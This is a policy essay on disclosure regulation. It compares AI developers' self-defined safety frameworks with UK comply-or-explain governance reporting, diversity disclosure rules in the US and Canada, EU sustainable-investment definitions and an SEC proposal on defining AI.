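The further apart the two sides' interests are, the wider the range of true values that "low" covers. If the developer wants the public's estimate to be at least 2.5 points below the truth, every developer says "low" and the public learns nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* shows that full revelation is possible when the two sides want the same thing and that talk is worthless when their interests are completely opposed.

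A reader should therefore ask what a developer would lose if the public underestimated its risk. A developer that expects to pay for accidents, or that needs a regulator's trust for years, has some reason to keep its terms meaningful. A developer that is about to sell shares may want the public to estimate its risk as low as possible.

### How people read silence and complexity

In these models, readers draw sensible conclusions, but experiments suggest that many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some subjects (senders) held private information that they could reveal to others (receivers) or withhold. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. With that feedback, the subjects moved towards full disclosure.

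The same researchers also studied senders who had to tell the truth but could make it hard to read, which is closer to the position of a developer writing a mandatory framework. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), 294 subjects aged 25 or under played 30 rounds of a game. In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose how many numbers, from 1 to 20, to split it into. A computer then generated that many whole numbers with the secret number as their sum, and the receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, while senders earned more when the guesses were high.

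If receivers had assumed the worst about long reports, every sender with a number above 1 would have had a reason to avoid them. In fact, senders with a 1 or 2 mostly used at least fifteen numbers in their reports, while those with a 9 or 10 mostly used five or fewer, in both cases over 72% of the time. Receivers given long reports guessed 4.2 on average, when the true average was 3.7.

The receivers knew what the senders were doing. The subjects' descriptions afterwards of how senders behaved implied that a receiver who looked only at a report's length should guess about 2.5 for a long one. Many seem to have trusted their arithmetic too much. Of the 160 who took a test with four similar sums, 34% got all four right, but 42% thought they had. The 2018 paper attributes the high guesses to overconfidence, while the published version, *Complex Disclosure* (2021), says receivers may instead have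 been naive about the senders' strategy.

The effect was modest, at half a point on a ten-point scale, and the median guess was right for every number. A regulator also has more than the 60 seconds the subjects had. But the subjects' sums had a right answer, which they learned after every round, and readers of a safety framework have neither advantage. A reader who misjudges what a developer means by "adequate" may never find out, because a dangerous model can go years without causing a catastrophe. These readers therefore mostly lack the feedback that made people in the laboratory suspicious of silence.

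*Strategic complexity in disclosure* cites evidence that company managers sometimes add complexity to hide things and sometimes to give more precise detail, so a long or complex disclosure is not proof of concealment. A developer with separate thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control will need more pages than one with a single vague promise, and its readers may learn more.

### The case for letting developers choose

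Legal definitions, which the argument so far seems to favour, are only as good as the knowledge used to write them, and developers know more than legislators about their own models. Developers see test results first and can adjust a threshold within weeks when a test turns out to be too easy, while a legislature might need years to do so.

Regulators in other fields have often faced this problem. One answer is to require firms to plan how they will control their risks, without prescribing what the plans contain. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this approach management-based regulation. A food factory, for example, might have to identify where contamination could enter its process, set limits at those points and keep records. A cannery and a dairy would write different plans, and a single legal limit might suit neither. The planning can make food safer even if no customer reads the plan.

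Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply similar reasoning to frontier AI. They contrast principles, such as requiring that systems be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as requiring developers to follow a set protocol when testing for dangerous capabilities. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they adapt less well and can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking.

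A law can also require firms to disclose the wrong information. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the distance between what a disclosure rule is meant to achieve and what it makes firms disclose the specification gap. California's AB 2013, for instance, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Shen and colleagues argue that such summaries give the public a general picture but are not enough for people who want to verify things for themselves.

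The example of the ten developers shows the same danger. If the legal threshold were 9, nine of them could say "adequate", and a reader's average error would fall only from 2.5 to 2.0. If the law prescribed a metric unrelated to risk, readers would learn nothing about risk from the ten exact figures.

When a firm defines its own threshold, the reader can see which harms it has considered and what evidence would worry it. A specialist who compares OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds can learn something about both companies that a uniform legal definition would not reveal. A risk score of 6 would not show whether the developer understood why its model was dangerous or what it planned to do about the danger.

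These are strong reasons to let developers choose their tests and safeguards, at least for now, but weaker reasons to let each developer decide what counts as adequate without outside review. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They therefore recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and probably adding more rules over time. A disclosure law that gives developers this freedom but appoints nobody to judge how they use it leaves out the oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

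They also say that different requirements may need different levels of detail. For instance, a law could fix the units in which developers report a result but let them choose the safeguards. Readers could then compare results, and the law would still preserve much of the benefit of the developers' expertise.

### Why a firm might write vaguely

A firm's definition can show how the firm thinks only if it is written clearly, and a binding policy gives the firm a reason to be vague. If a developer promises outside evaluators twenty days with each model, giving them fifteen breaks the promise, but it probably wouldn't if the developer had promised only "appropriate" time.

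The size of the penalty for breaking a promise affects whether readers can tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a precise promise earns a developer $2 million in goodwill, and breaking it brings a fine of $10 million. A careful developer has a 10% chance of breaking it, so its fines average $1 million. A careless developer has a 40% chance, so its fines average $4 million. Only the careful developer gains by being precise, so the careless one writes vaguely, and readers can treat vagueness as a warning.

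If the legislature raises the fine to $30 million, precision costs the careful developer $3 million on average, which is more than it gains. Both developers then write vaguely, so the higher fine makes their documents less informative. If the fine is only $2 million, both write precisely, but the careless developer still breaks its promise 40% of the time. The example assumes that every breach brings a fine, that nobody can breach a vague promise, and that the fine does not make the careless developer more careful. In practice, a higher fine might make that developer more careful, but only if its promise is precise enough to be breached.

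Readers could offset the incentive to be vague by treating a vague promise as they should treat silence. Large customers and insurers might do this if they had specialists to read the documents. The experiments suggest that ordinary readers won't do this reliably without feedback.

The law could instead make it harder for firms to be vague. It could require measurable thresholds, as the EU Code of Practice does, or let a regulator reject a framework that is too loose to test. Courts could read an ambiguous promise against the firm that wrote it, so that "appropriate time" might mean more days than the firm had planned. Any of these would reduce the protection that vague wording gives a firm, although a firm required to give numbers could still choose ones that are very easy to meet. A legal minimum would limit this, but the legislature or regulator would need to know where to set it.

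A legislature could also make precise promises less risky for developers by borrowing from comply or explain. A developer that missed its twenty-day promise would avoid the fine if it promptly published the shortfall and its reasons, but would still be fined for concealing it. That would encourage careful developers to put numbers in their promises again. It would also weaken the promises, since a developer in a hurry could release its model after fifteen days and publish an explanation.

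## How well have companies explained themselves under corporate governance codes?

A developer's published reasons for missing a promise help readers only if those reasons are informative. British listed companies have had to explain their departures from a governance code since 1993, so there is a long record to examine. Most companies comply with most provisions. Those that depart have often given reasons that could apply to almost any firm, and some have given none.

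### What companies wrote between 1998 and 2004

*Corporate Governance in the UK*, by London School of Economics researchers Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), checked the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large London-listed companies, against eight provisions of the Combined Code, Cadbury's successor. The reports ran from December 1998 to June 2004. One provision called for a senior independent director, a non-executive, other than the chair, to whom people could take concerns. Another called for executives' contracts or notice periods of a year or less.

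The researchers had 10,288 cases in which a company either followed a provision or did not. Companies complied in 84.7% of them, and the rate rose from 76.7% at the start of the period to 91.4% at the end.

The researchers sorted the remaining 1,576 departures by whether the company gave no explanation, a general one or a specific one. A specific explanation had to contain verifiable facts about the company's own circumstances. One that counted as specific came from the industrial group BBA, which wrote in 1998 that it had not appointed a senior independent director because three new non-executives had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters's 1999 statement that it considered such an appointment unnecessary at present counted as general.

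Companies gave no explanation for 17% of their departures from the code, although the code required one. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues estimate that for a typical provision, about 90 companies in 100 complied, two departed without explanation, six gave an unconvincing explanation and two gave a genuine one. Companies gave a specific explanation for more than 40% of departures from the provision on the senior independent director, but for only 14% of departures from the one on the nomination committee.

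These figures overstate how well the companies explained themselves, because the researchers did not assess whether a specific reason was a good one. For example, they counted GlaxoSmithKline's 2002 explanation as specific. The company argued that one-year contracts would make its executives' pay less competitive and its intellectual property less secure, but a shareholder might have suspected that the executives simply preferred longer contracts. The researchers also found some inaccurate explanations. Their journal article *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) again reports rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations.

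The study mostly covers provisions that an outsider can check by counting directors or reading a contract. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues left out the provision on internal control because they lacked the information to judge compliance. The 84.7% is therefore weak evidence about the loosest parts of the code, which most resemble a promise of "adequate" safeguards.

The researchers also used their counts to estimate where flexibility was worth having. One rule probably doesn't suit everyone if many companies give specific reasons for departing from it, but companies are probably using the freedom badly if most of them give no explanation. Companies that departed from the provision on a senior independent director clearly gave specific reasons more often than they gave none. The reverse was true of the rules that a third of the board be non-executive and that most non-executives be independent.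 Since 98% and 95% of companies already complied with those two rules, the researchers thought that little would be lost by making them compulsory. They accepted that a company might have had a good reason for departing from a rule and not published it, but found such an omission puzzling.

### What shareholders did about poor explanations

Comply or explain relies on investors to punish bad explanations, and the same study suggests that they mostly didn't. It compared two hypothetical portfolios. One held companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations, and the other held companies that departed from the code with a general explanation or none. The first returned 5% a year more than the second. Among companies with similar size and book-to-market ratios, the gap exceeded 12% a year.

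Faure-Grimaud and colleagues conclude that poor explanations were a sign of poor governance and that investors had not fully noticed. If they had, they would have sold those companies' shares, and the lower prices would have narrowed the gap in later returns. The researchers did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, although they expected it to differ between the groups. Companies already in trouble may also write worse explanations, so the gap doesn't show that better explanations would have improved returns.

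Companies' behaviour over time also suggests that nobody was pressing them to explain better. Most kept the same explanation until they switched to full compliance. The average quality of explanations rose after 2001, partly because companies with poor explanations started complying sooner than those with good ones. Companies that stopped complying with a provision usually gave no explanation, and only one in the sample gave a specific, verifiable reason that was not purely temporary.

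The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors. It told shareholders that its directors were mindful of the code's provisions and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company did well. In 2004 Morrison took over its rival Safeway, and that July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, quickly followed by three more. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. By July 2005 its shares had lagged the FTSE 100 index by nearly 40%.

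Morrison's shareholders had been able to read about its board for years before losing money led them to act. They then pushed the company to comply rather than to explain itself better. In a 2005 letter to the *Financial Times*, one company chairman complained that some shareholder organisations ignored explanations or criticised companies for not ticking every box.

According to FM magazine's *FRC guidance on recognising value of flexible governance reporting*, the FRC acknowledges that companies, investors and their advisers have come to regard departures from the code with suspicion. Suspicion of weak explanations would be useful. But if investors mark down every departure alike, a company gains nothing by explaining itself well and has a reason to claim compliance wherever the wording allows.

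### What counts as a good explanation

The FRC's five criteria are background, rationale, risks, timing and clarity. The code recommends bringing in an outsider to review the board's performance at least every three years, and the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) includes two explanations for not doing so. The table paraphrases both explanations and compares them with four of the criteria.

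| What a reader needs | Weak explanation | Stronger explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Background | None | An outside review fell due in 2021, and many directors changed over three years |
| Why the company departed | The board thought its own method was enough | The nomination committee considered an outside review each year and decided that it would be of limited use while the board was changing |
| What it did instead | An internal review by anonymous questionnaire | Internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024, using a third party's survey |
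| Risks | Only an assurance that anonymity would encourage honesty | None discussed |
| When it will comply | Nothing | The board will choose a method for 2025 during that year |

A shareholder can argue with the stronger version. They might reply that a board with many new members is exactly the kind an outsider should review. They would also notice that the company had put off the review for three years and still had not promised one. The weak version gives them nothing to dispute, because it leaves out when an outsider last reviewed the board and why none did this time.

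The FRC has also collected vague explanations for having a chair who was not independent when appointed. One company wrote that it had fully explained and justified the matter when it made the appointment, so readers have to find an older document. Another wrote that its non-executives had determined that the chair continued to lead the board effectively. The FRC expects the company to explain why a new, independent chair might not have the same skills or better ones, and what it is doing about the risk to the board's effectiveness. But the FRC calls the five criteria a checklist and lets each company decide how far to address each one, so companies have some discretion over what makes an explanation complete.

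Companies have become better at identifying which provisions they depart from. An earlier FRC review, covered in FM magazine's *UK FRC*, found unexplained departures and boilerplate. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026), by November 2026 almost all companies that reported a departure clearly identified the provision, but the FRC thought the explanations could improve.

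The number of companies reporting any departure from the code has varied widely. The FRC counted 73 in its 2022 review, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. In *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), the first review under the 2024 code, it found 39 in a sample of 100. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that the FRC considers this broadly consistent with a longer-term pattern of about a third. That pattern fits the last three reviews better than the two before them.

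Some of the fall before 2025 probably reflects real changes in conduct. Many companies used to depart from a provision that aligns executives' pension contributions with those of other staff, but only three did in the 2025 review. The rise in 2026 is a little larger than chance would usually produce between two random samples of 100. More companies may have departed from the code, or more may have admitted it. The count doesn't show which, because companies that wrongly claim full compliance, as the FRC has found several doing, are counted as complying.

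### When the wording makes an explanation unnecessary

A company that explains a departure from the code badly still discloses which provision it departed from, so readers can see that the reason is weak and ask for a better one. When a company complies because the provision is loose, its statement may be true and it owes no explanation, so readers have no disclosed departure to question.

The Combined Code called for a clear division of responsibilities at the head of a company. In 2001, the housebuilder Wilson Bowden disclosed that Mr Wilson was both chairman and chief executive, but added that its board considered the code's requirements satisfied. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues treated this as a departure with a general explanation. Readers could disagree with the board because the company had disclosed a fact that they could compare with the code. If the fact had been harder to see, they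 would have had only the board's opinion.

Under a newer provision, audit committees should follow a minimum standard for their dealings with the external auditor. Under the FRC's guidance, a committee that follows only the points relevant to its company still complies with the code, as long as the annual report makes clear which points it followed and which it did not. A committee reports a departure only if it follows none of the standard.

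In the 2025 review, before this provision took effect, 63% of the FTSE 100 companies and 51% of the FTSE 250 companies sampled mentioned the standard. A year later all of them did, but Macfarlanes report that many stated that they had complied, without explaining what had changed or how the standard had influenced the committee's work. The new provision clearly affected company reporting, but statements of that kind don't show whether audit committees changed their practices as a result.

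Better guidance on explanations, and investors who read them, can help with the first failure. Neither does much about the second, because a company that claims compliance doesn't have to explain anything. To address that, a regulator would have to tighten the provision or require the company to publish the facts behind its claim.

### Provision 29 and "material controls"

Provision 29 of the 2024 code will test this on a large scale. It requires the board to monitor the company's controls over finances, operations, reporting and legal compliance, and to review their effectiveness at least once a year. These controls might include a second signature on large payments or a check on who can enter a computer system. Deloitte's *Provision 29 the countdown is on* sets out the new requirements: the board is to declare whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, describe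 any that were not, and report what it has done or will do about them. As with any provision, a board can decline and explain why.

The board also decides which controls are material, although the FRC notes that a control may be material even if it does not relate to one of the company's principal risks.

Suppose two retailers each have 300 controls, and the same five have failed at both. The first classes 30 as material, including none of the five. The second classes 120 as material, including all five. The first can truthfully declare that its material controls were effective, while the second has to report five failures. A reader who compared only the declarations would prefer the first, although the second examined its business more closely.

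Readers will have a little more to go on than the declaration, because the FRC expects the report to describe how the board monitored and reviewed the controls and how it reached its decision, in most cases within two pages. If the first retailer described its 30 controls by type, an analyst might notice that something was missing. But some detail will stay private for good reason. Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* reports that the FRC advises companies not to disclose specific technical controls for cyber security, and that it says a declaration does not guarantee that no cyber incident will follow. That is reasonable, since effective controls reduce risk without removing it, but it means that even a serious breach in March would not prove December's declaration wrong.

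The first declarations are due in 2027, and companies do not have to adopt the provision early, according to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*. In November 2026, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Governance* (2026) still described the disclosures as a matter for the following year's annual reports.

Some boards already made similar statements under the previous code. The clothing retailer Next reported that its board was satisfied its material controls had operated effectively in the year to January 2025. The FRC reprinted Next's account of its review as an example of good practice. The account describes 20 operational areas, a grid for scoring risks and two evaluations a year, but does not list the controls the board counted as material.

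Other companies disclosed much less. All 100 companies in the FRC's 2025 sample said they had reviewed their systems, but 46 only confirmed that the review had taken place. 27 companies said only that their systems were adequate or effective, 17 said only that they had found no weaknesses, 16 said both, and 40 did not report an outcome. Provision 29 should at least reduce that last group, since a board that neither makes a declaration nor explains why not would clearly breach the rule.

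Provision 29 may also be changing conduct before any board has made a declaration under it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 92 of the 100 companies in the 2026 review reported some preparation for the provision, and some had already disclosed weaknesses in their controls. The transport company FirstGroup had developed a system for confirming that its controls work and planned to recruit staff. These are the companies' own accounts. Grant Thornton's *Provision 29 what to prioritise as first year reporting approaches* found in 2025 that 45% of companies had only partly met the spirit of the provision. Grant Thornton advises companies on the subject.

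It is still unclear how much the declarations will reveal. ICAEW's *What do boards expect to declare under Provision 29?* (2026) reported interviews with audit committee chairs in February, and few of them could say precisely what the declarations would contain. The FRC had deliberately avoided giving detailed guidance or templates. This lets each board write for its own business, but analysts will have to work out for themselves how to compare a hundred different declarations.

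### What privately held AI developers lack

Even these mixed results came from companies with a public share price, voting shareholders, an annual report in a familiar format and a body that reads the reports. A privately held AI developer has some of these only in part.

Investors in a private AI developer usually can't sell their shares on an exchange when they dislike a disclosure, so the public can't see their concern in a daily share price. They may still have a lot of influence. A large investor may sit on the board and see test results that no public shareholder would, but the public doesn't see explanations given there. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues accept that a listed company might justify a departure privately to its main shareholders, but argue that it could then publish the same reasons at little extra cost. That argument is weaker for an AI developer whose reasons include details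 of a dangerous capability.

The frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires partly make up for the missing annual report, but the act doesn't set out a code and require developers to disclose where they depart from it. Publication alone also doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the disclosures as the FRC does when it samples 100 annual reports, counts departures and reprints good examples for other companies to copy. METR has compared the published AI frameworks, but as a research organisation it can't demand a better explanation. The EU's AI Office can, but developers' answers go to the Office and not to the public.

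Private companies' reporting can be publicly reviewed too. In the UK, large private companies can report against the Wates Principles, under which they apply a set of governance principles and explain how they did so. Mondaq's *Corporate governance FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies* describes a review that found their reporting generally strong on risk management and weaker on company purpose and board composition. A government could appoint someone to review AI developers' frameworks in the same way. Only about a dozen frameworks had been published by the end of 2025, so the reviewer could read all of them every year rather than a sample.

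Governance codes mainly protect shareholders, who judge a company's explanations and lose money if they misjudge them. The largest gap is that most of the people whom an AI-assisted attack might harm own no shares in the developer, and a stock market listing would not change that. Meta and Google's parent company are already listed, and their shareholders have reason to care about such harm mainly because it could lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

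Shareholders may also act too late. Morrison's investors waited for profit warnings, and there was still time to rebuild the board. If investors in an AI developer waited for similar evidence of a catastrophic risk, they might not get it until the catastrophe happened. Smaller incidents could warn them earlier, but only if the developer had to report them and could not choose a definition of "incident" that excluded them.

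## What changed when regulators defined a term they had left open?

Companies reported on board diversity and sustainable investment under their own definitions before a regulator or stock exchange set one, so reporting before and after the change can be compared. In American filings, companies still define "artificial intelligence" themselves, and the main proposal for change would let them keep their own definitions as long as they published them.

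### Diversity as each American board saw it

In December 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose whether they consider diversity when choosing board candidates and, if so, how. A company with a diversity policy must also describe how it carries out the policy and judges whether the policy works. The SEC deliberately left "diversity" undefined. It expected some companies to focus on race, gender and national origin, and others to include viewpoint, education, skills and professional experience.

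The law professor Aaron Dhir studied what companies did with that freedom in *Challenging Boardroom Homogeneity* (2015). He analysed the proxy statements that the very large companies in the S&P 100 sent to shareholders before votes during the rule's first four years. The companies most often described diversity in terms of directors' experience and other qualities unrelated to identity. By that definition, a company could truthfully call a board of nine white men diverse if they came from banking, engineering and the army.

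That use of the word is defensible, since a board of nine bankers has a weakness. But an investor who wanted to know about sex or race often couldn't find out from the statement, and couldn't compare two companies that used the word differently.

The rule also left "policy" undefined, so a company that considered diversity but said it had no formal policy did not have to assess whether its approach worked. In a 2016 speech, Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said companies' disclosures had generally been vague and had changed little since the rule took effect. Very few companies had disclosed a formal policy, so readers learned very little about results.

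Women held about 16% of board seats at S&P 500 companies in 2010 and 21% in 2016, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that rise the rule caused, but an increase of five percentage points in six years doesn't suggest a large effect.

### Canada counts women, then other groups

Canadian regulators chose a category that left companies little to interpret. Since 31 December 2014, most provinces have required companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange to disclose how many of their directors and how many of their executives are women. Companies must also disclose whether they have a policy on finding women directors and a target for the number of women on the board, and explain why if they lack either.

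Companies' counts of women directors became comparable at once. In the first annual review by the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the umbrella body for the provincial regulators, women held 11% of board seats and about half of the companies had no woman director. The companies' explanations were less useful. Only about 7% of companies had set a target for women on the board, and many of the rest wrote that they chose directors on merit, which almost any company could say.

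By the ninth review, in 2023, women held 27% of board seats in the Canadian sample, up 16 points in eight years. Over the same period, women's share of S&P 500 board seats rose 13 points, from 20% to 33%, although the SEC still had not defined diversity. The comparison is rough because the Canadian sample includes many small companies and started from a lower base, but it gives little reason to credit the Canadian rule with most of the rise.

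A federal rule widened the categories in 2020. It requires public companies incorporated under the Canada Business Corporations Act to report on four designated groups defined in employment law: women, Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and members of visible minorities. In the first year, members of visible minorities held about 4% of board seats, while Indigenous people and people with disabilities each held well under 1%. Reports under the earlier rule could not have shown this, because a company could report good progress on women and disclose nothing about anyone else. The figures depend on directors identifying themselves as members of these groups, so they may miss people who would rather not disclose a disability to their employer.

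In 2023 the CSA consulted on two versions of a broader rule. One would have each company describe its own approach and choose which groups to discuss. The other, which Ontario's regulator favoured, would have every company fill in the same table for the same groups. The regulators had not agreed on a version when they paused the project in April 2025.

### Nasdaq's fixed definition

The Nasdaq stock exchange proposed a diversity rule in December 2020, eleven years after the SEC's rule. It could not use its companies' disclosures to count their diverse directors, because the companies defined diversity inconsistently and disclosed very little about race. So Nasdaq could not say exactly how many companies its rule would affect, but it estimated that more than three-quarters would fall short.

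Nasdaq's rule, which the SEC approved in August 2021, counted a director as diverse if they identified as female, as a member of an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority, or as LGBTQ+. Each company had to publish a matrix, a standard table showing how many directors were in each category and how many had not disclosed. Most companies also had to either have at least two diverse directors, including one woman and one person who was LGBTQ+ or from an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority, or explain why they did not. Nasdaq would check that a company had given an explanation but not whether it was a good one.

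The matrix let an investor compare hundreds of boards in an afternoon, but Nasdaq's categories left out characteristics such as military service and disability. A company could write about directors with these characteristics but could not count them towards the target.

The definition didn't last long enough for a fair test of its effect on boards. Companies needed one diverse director by the end of 2023, but the second was not due until the end of 2025 or 2026, depending on the market tier. On 11 December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the SEC's approval of the rule by nine votes to eight. The majority objected to the SEC's authority rather than the wording of the definition, holding that the rule was not related closely enough to the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act. The vague 2009 rule remained in force.

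Pressure from investors probably changed boards more than either rule did. In 2017 BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, began campaigns for more women on boards, which they could back with votes against directors. *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity* (Gormley, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares companies in which the three held larger and smaller stakes. It estimates that the campaigns led American companies to add at least 2.5 times as many women directors in 2019 as in 2016. The legal duty to disclose did not change in a way that would explain the increase.

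The rise in appointments of Black directors also seems to have had a cause other than Nasdaq's rule. Spencer Stuart found that Black directors made up 33% of new independent directors at S&P 500 companies in its 2021 count, up from 11% a year earlier. Companies made those appointments after the protests over the killing of George Floyd and before the SEC had approved the rule. Disclosure may still have helped investors, even where it had little effect by itself, because they need to know who sits on a board before they can vote on its make-up.

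That pressure has since weakened. JD Supra's *2026 Proxy Season Update* reports that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote, has dropped diversity from its voting recommendations, and that its rival Glass Lewis now emphasises "cognitive diversity". That term is close to how most of the companies Dhir studied had themselves defined diversity.

### What fund managers called sustainable

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, which has applied since March 2021, defines "sustainable investment". The money must go to an economic activity that contributes to an environmental or social objective and does no significant harm to any such objective, and the companies must follow good governance practices. But the regulation doesn't specify how large the contribution must be or how to measure it. In April 2023 the European Commission confirmed that managers had to make their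 own assessment and disclose their method.

These choices can move a fund's reported sustainable share from zero to 100%. Suppose a fund holds equal stakes in ten engineering companies, each of which earns 30% of its revenue from wind turbines and the rest from ordinary machinery. One manager counts a whole company as sustainable if at least 20% of its revenue qualifies, and reports that the fund is 100% sustainable. A second counts only the qualifying revenue and reports 30%. A third counts whole companies but sets the threshold at 50%, and reports zero. Managers have used both whole-company and revenue-based methods, so a saver who compared two funds' percentages could easily pick the one with the looser method.

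The regulation also sorts funds by what they claim. Article 8 covers funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 covers those with sustainable investment as their objective. Lawmakers meant these as disclosure categories, but the industry marketed them as quality labels, with Article 9 as the higher grade.

The Commission then clarified that an Article 9 fund should hold only sustainable investments, apart from assets such as cash and hedges. Managers quickly moved funds from Article 9 down to Article 8. The research company Morningstar counted 307 funds that moved in the last quarter of 2022, just before more detailed reporting rules took effect. They held €175 billion, about 40% of the assets in the Article 9 category.

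A saver looking at Article 9 in early 2023 would therefore have found fewer funds making a more demanding claim. But managers could move a fund between categories without selling any shares. The Commission had also fixed how much of an Article 9 fund must be sustainable but not what counted as sustainable, so a manager with a broad enough definition could keep the label without changing the portfolio.

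The EU Taxonomy, a separate law, supplies the missing criteria for environmental activities. A carmaker could count cars as sustainable if they emitted less than 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre until the end of 2025, and only zero-emission cars after that. It must also avoid significant harm to the Taxonomy's other objectives. Analysts who apply such criteria to the same factory should get much more similar results than managers who each invent their own test.

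The Taxonomy also has drawbacks. It covers no social objectives, and an activity without criteria does not count even if it is useful. Many funds committed to a minimum Taxonomy share of zero, partly because the companies they held had not yet published the data, so the stricter measure often revealed little about those funds. Gathering the data was also expensive. In July 2025 the Commission adopted simpler templates that, by its own count, cut data points by 64% for non-financial companies and 89% for financial ones. Fixed criteria also led to a long dispute among governments, after which some gas and nuclear power qualified from 2023.

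A rule on fund names had a clearer effect on what funds held. Guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) have applied to existing funds since May 2025. A fund with a word such as "sustainable" in its name must use at least 80% of its investments to meet its environmental or social aims, and must exclude companies whose share of revenue from fossil fuels exceeds set limits. Managers could sell the excluded companies or drop the word. Some sold, but hundreds of funds changed their names, and a renamed fund could keep the same holdings. ESMA also required funds called "sustainable" to invest "meaningfully" in sustainable investments without defining "meaningfully", and within months it had to publish guidance that less than half might not be enough.

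In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the definition of sustainable investment from the disclosure regulation. Three product categories would replace it: sustainable, transition (for investments on a credible path to becoming sustainable) and ESG basics (for other funds that take account of environmental, social and governance factors). A fund in any category would have to put at least 70% of its portfolio into its stated strategy and exclude certain companies. A sustainable or transition fund would count as meeting the 70% test if at least 15% of its investments were aligned with the Taxonomy. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text, and the proposal gives funds 18 months after the law enters into force, so the categories are unlikely to apply before 2028.

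The 70% test would still leave managers some choice over which investments match their strategy, so it would be less definitive than it appears. The exclusions would probably do more to make funds comparable, because an analyst can check whether a fund follows them by looking at a list of its holdings.

### A definition of artificial intelligence for each company

In March 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee held a panel on what companies disclose about AI. *SEC committee tackles inconsistent corporate AI disclosures* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the committee heard that a clear definition from the SEC could help resolve the inconsistencies between companies. In December the committee made a weaker recommendation, asking the SEC to require companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how the board oversees its deployment, "if any", and report separately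 on AI's material effects on internal operations and on consumers.

A company could write its own definition of AI or borrow one from a federal law or standards body, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee blamed inconsistent AI disclosures partly on the lack of a single accepted definition, and partly on unclear materiality standards that led companies to overstate or underreport their use of AI. It cited figures showing that only 40% of S&P 500 companies provided AI-related disclosures and 15% disclosed anything about board oversight, while 60% viewed AI as a material risk. The 40% and 60% figures are hard to reconcile because companies generally have to disclose material risks, so they may come from different years or count different things.

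Publishing a definition would help most with statements about a company's own use of AI. Suppose two insurers both report that AI handles most of their claims. One means a statistical formula it has used since 2005, and the other means a new system built on a large language model. Their definitions would show an investor that they are describing different businesses, although the percentage of claims each reports still couldn't be compared. A borrowed definition might not reveal the difference. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives, which could include both insurers' systems.

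The words "if any" repeat the design of the 2009 diversity rule, which required a company to say whether it considered diversity and, if so, how. A company without board oversight of AI could comply by saying so. According to the securities-law blog freewritings.law, probably no company would admit this, and all would likely use generic language. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, worried that asking about oversight could push companies to set up a "superfluous" oversight function. Both outcomes are possible, but only a new oversight function would change companies' conduct.

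### The dissent and the SEC's reply

The committee adopted the recommendation on 4 December 2025 with 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). One member, John Gulliver, was concerned that the recommendation would add disclosure requirements when the SEC wanted to streamline them, as Ervine (2025) reports in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*. A member who voted against it objected similarly that the recommendations were going in "the exact opposite direction as the Commission", as quoted in The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability.

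Commissioner Peirce asked why the SEC should try to define AI, an emerging technology, when the companies using it could do so. But Mark Uyeda (2025), in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, thought companies might struggle to define it, especially to separate ordinary automation from machine learning, and doubted that they could isolate AI's effects from the rest of their business. Caroline Crenshaw (2025), in *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee*, called the recommendation "very helpful".

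Peirce also questioned whether inconsistency was a problem. She argued that a new company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global one, so their disclosures should differ. She is right that the content should differ, but that doesn't justify using one word for different things. Investors can learn that two companies use AI differently only if they know what each company means by "AI".

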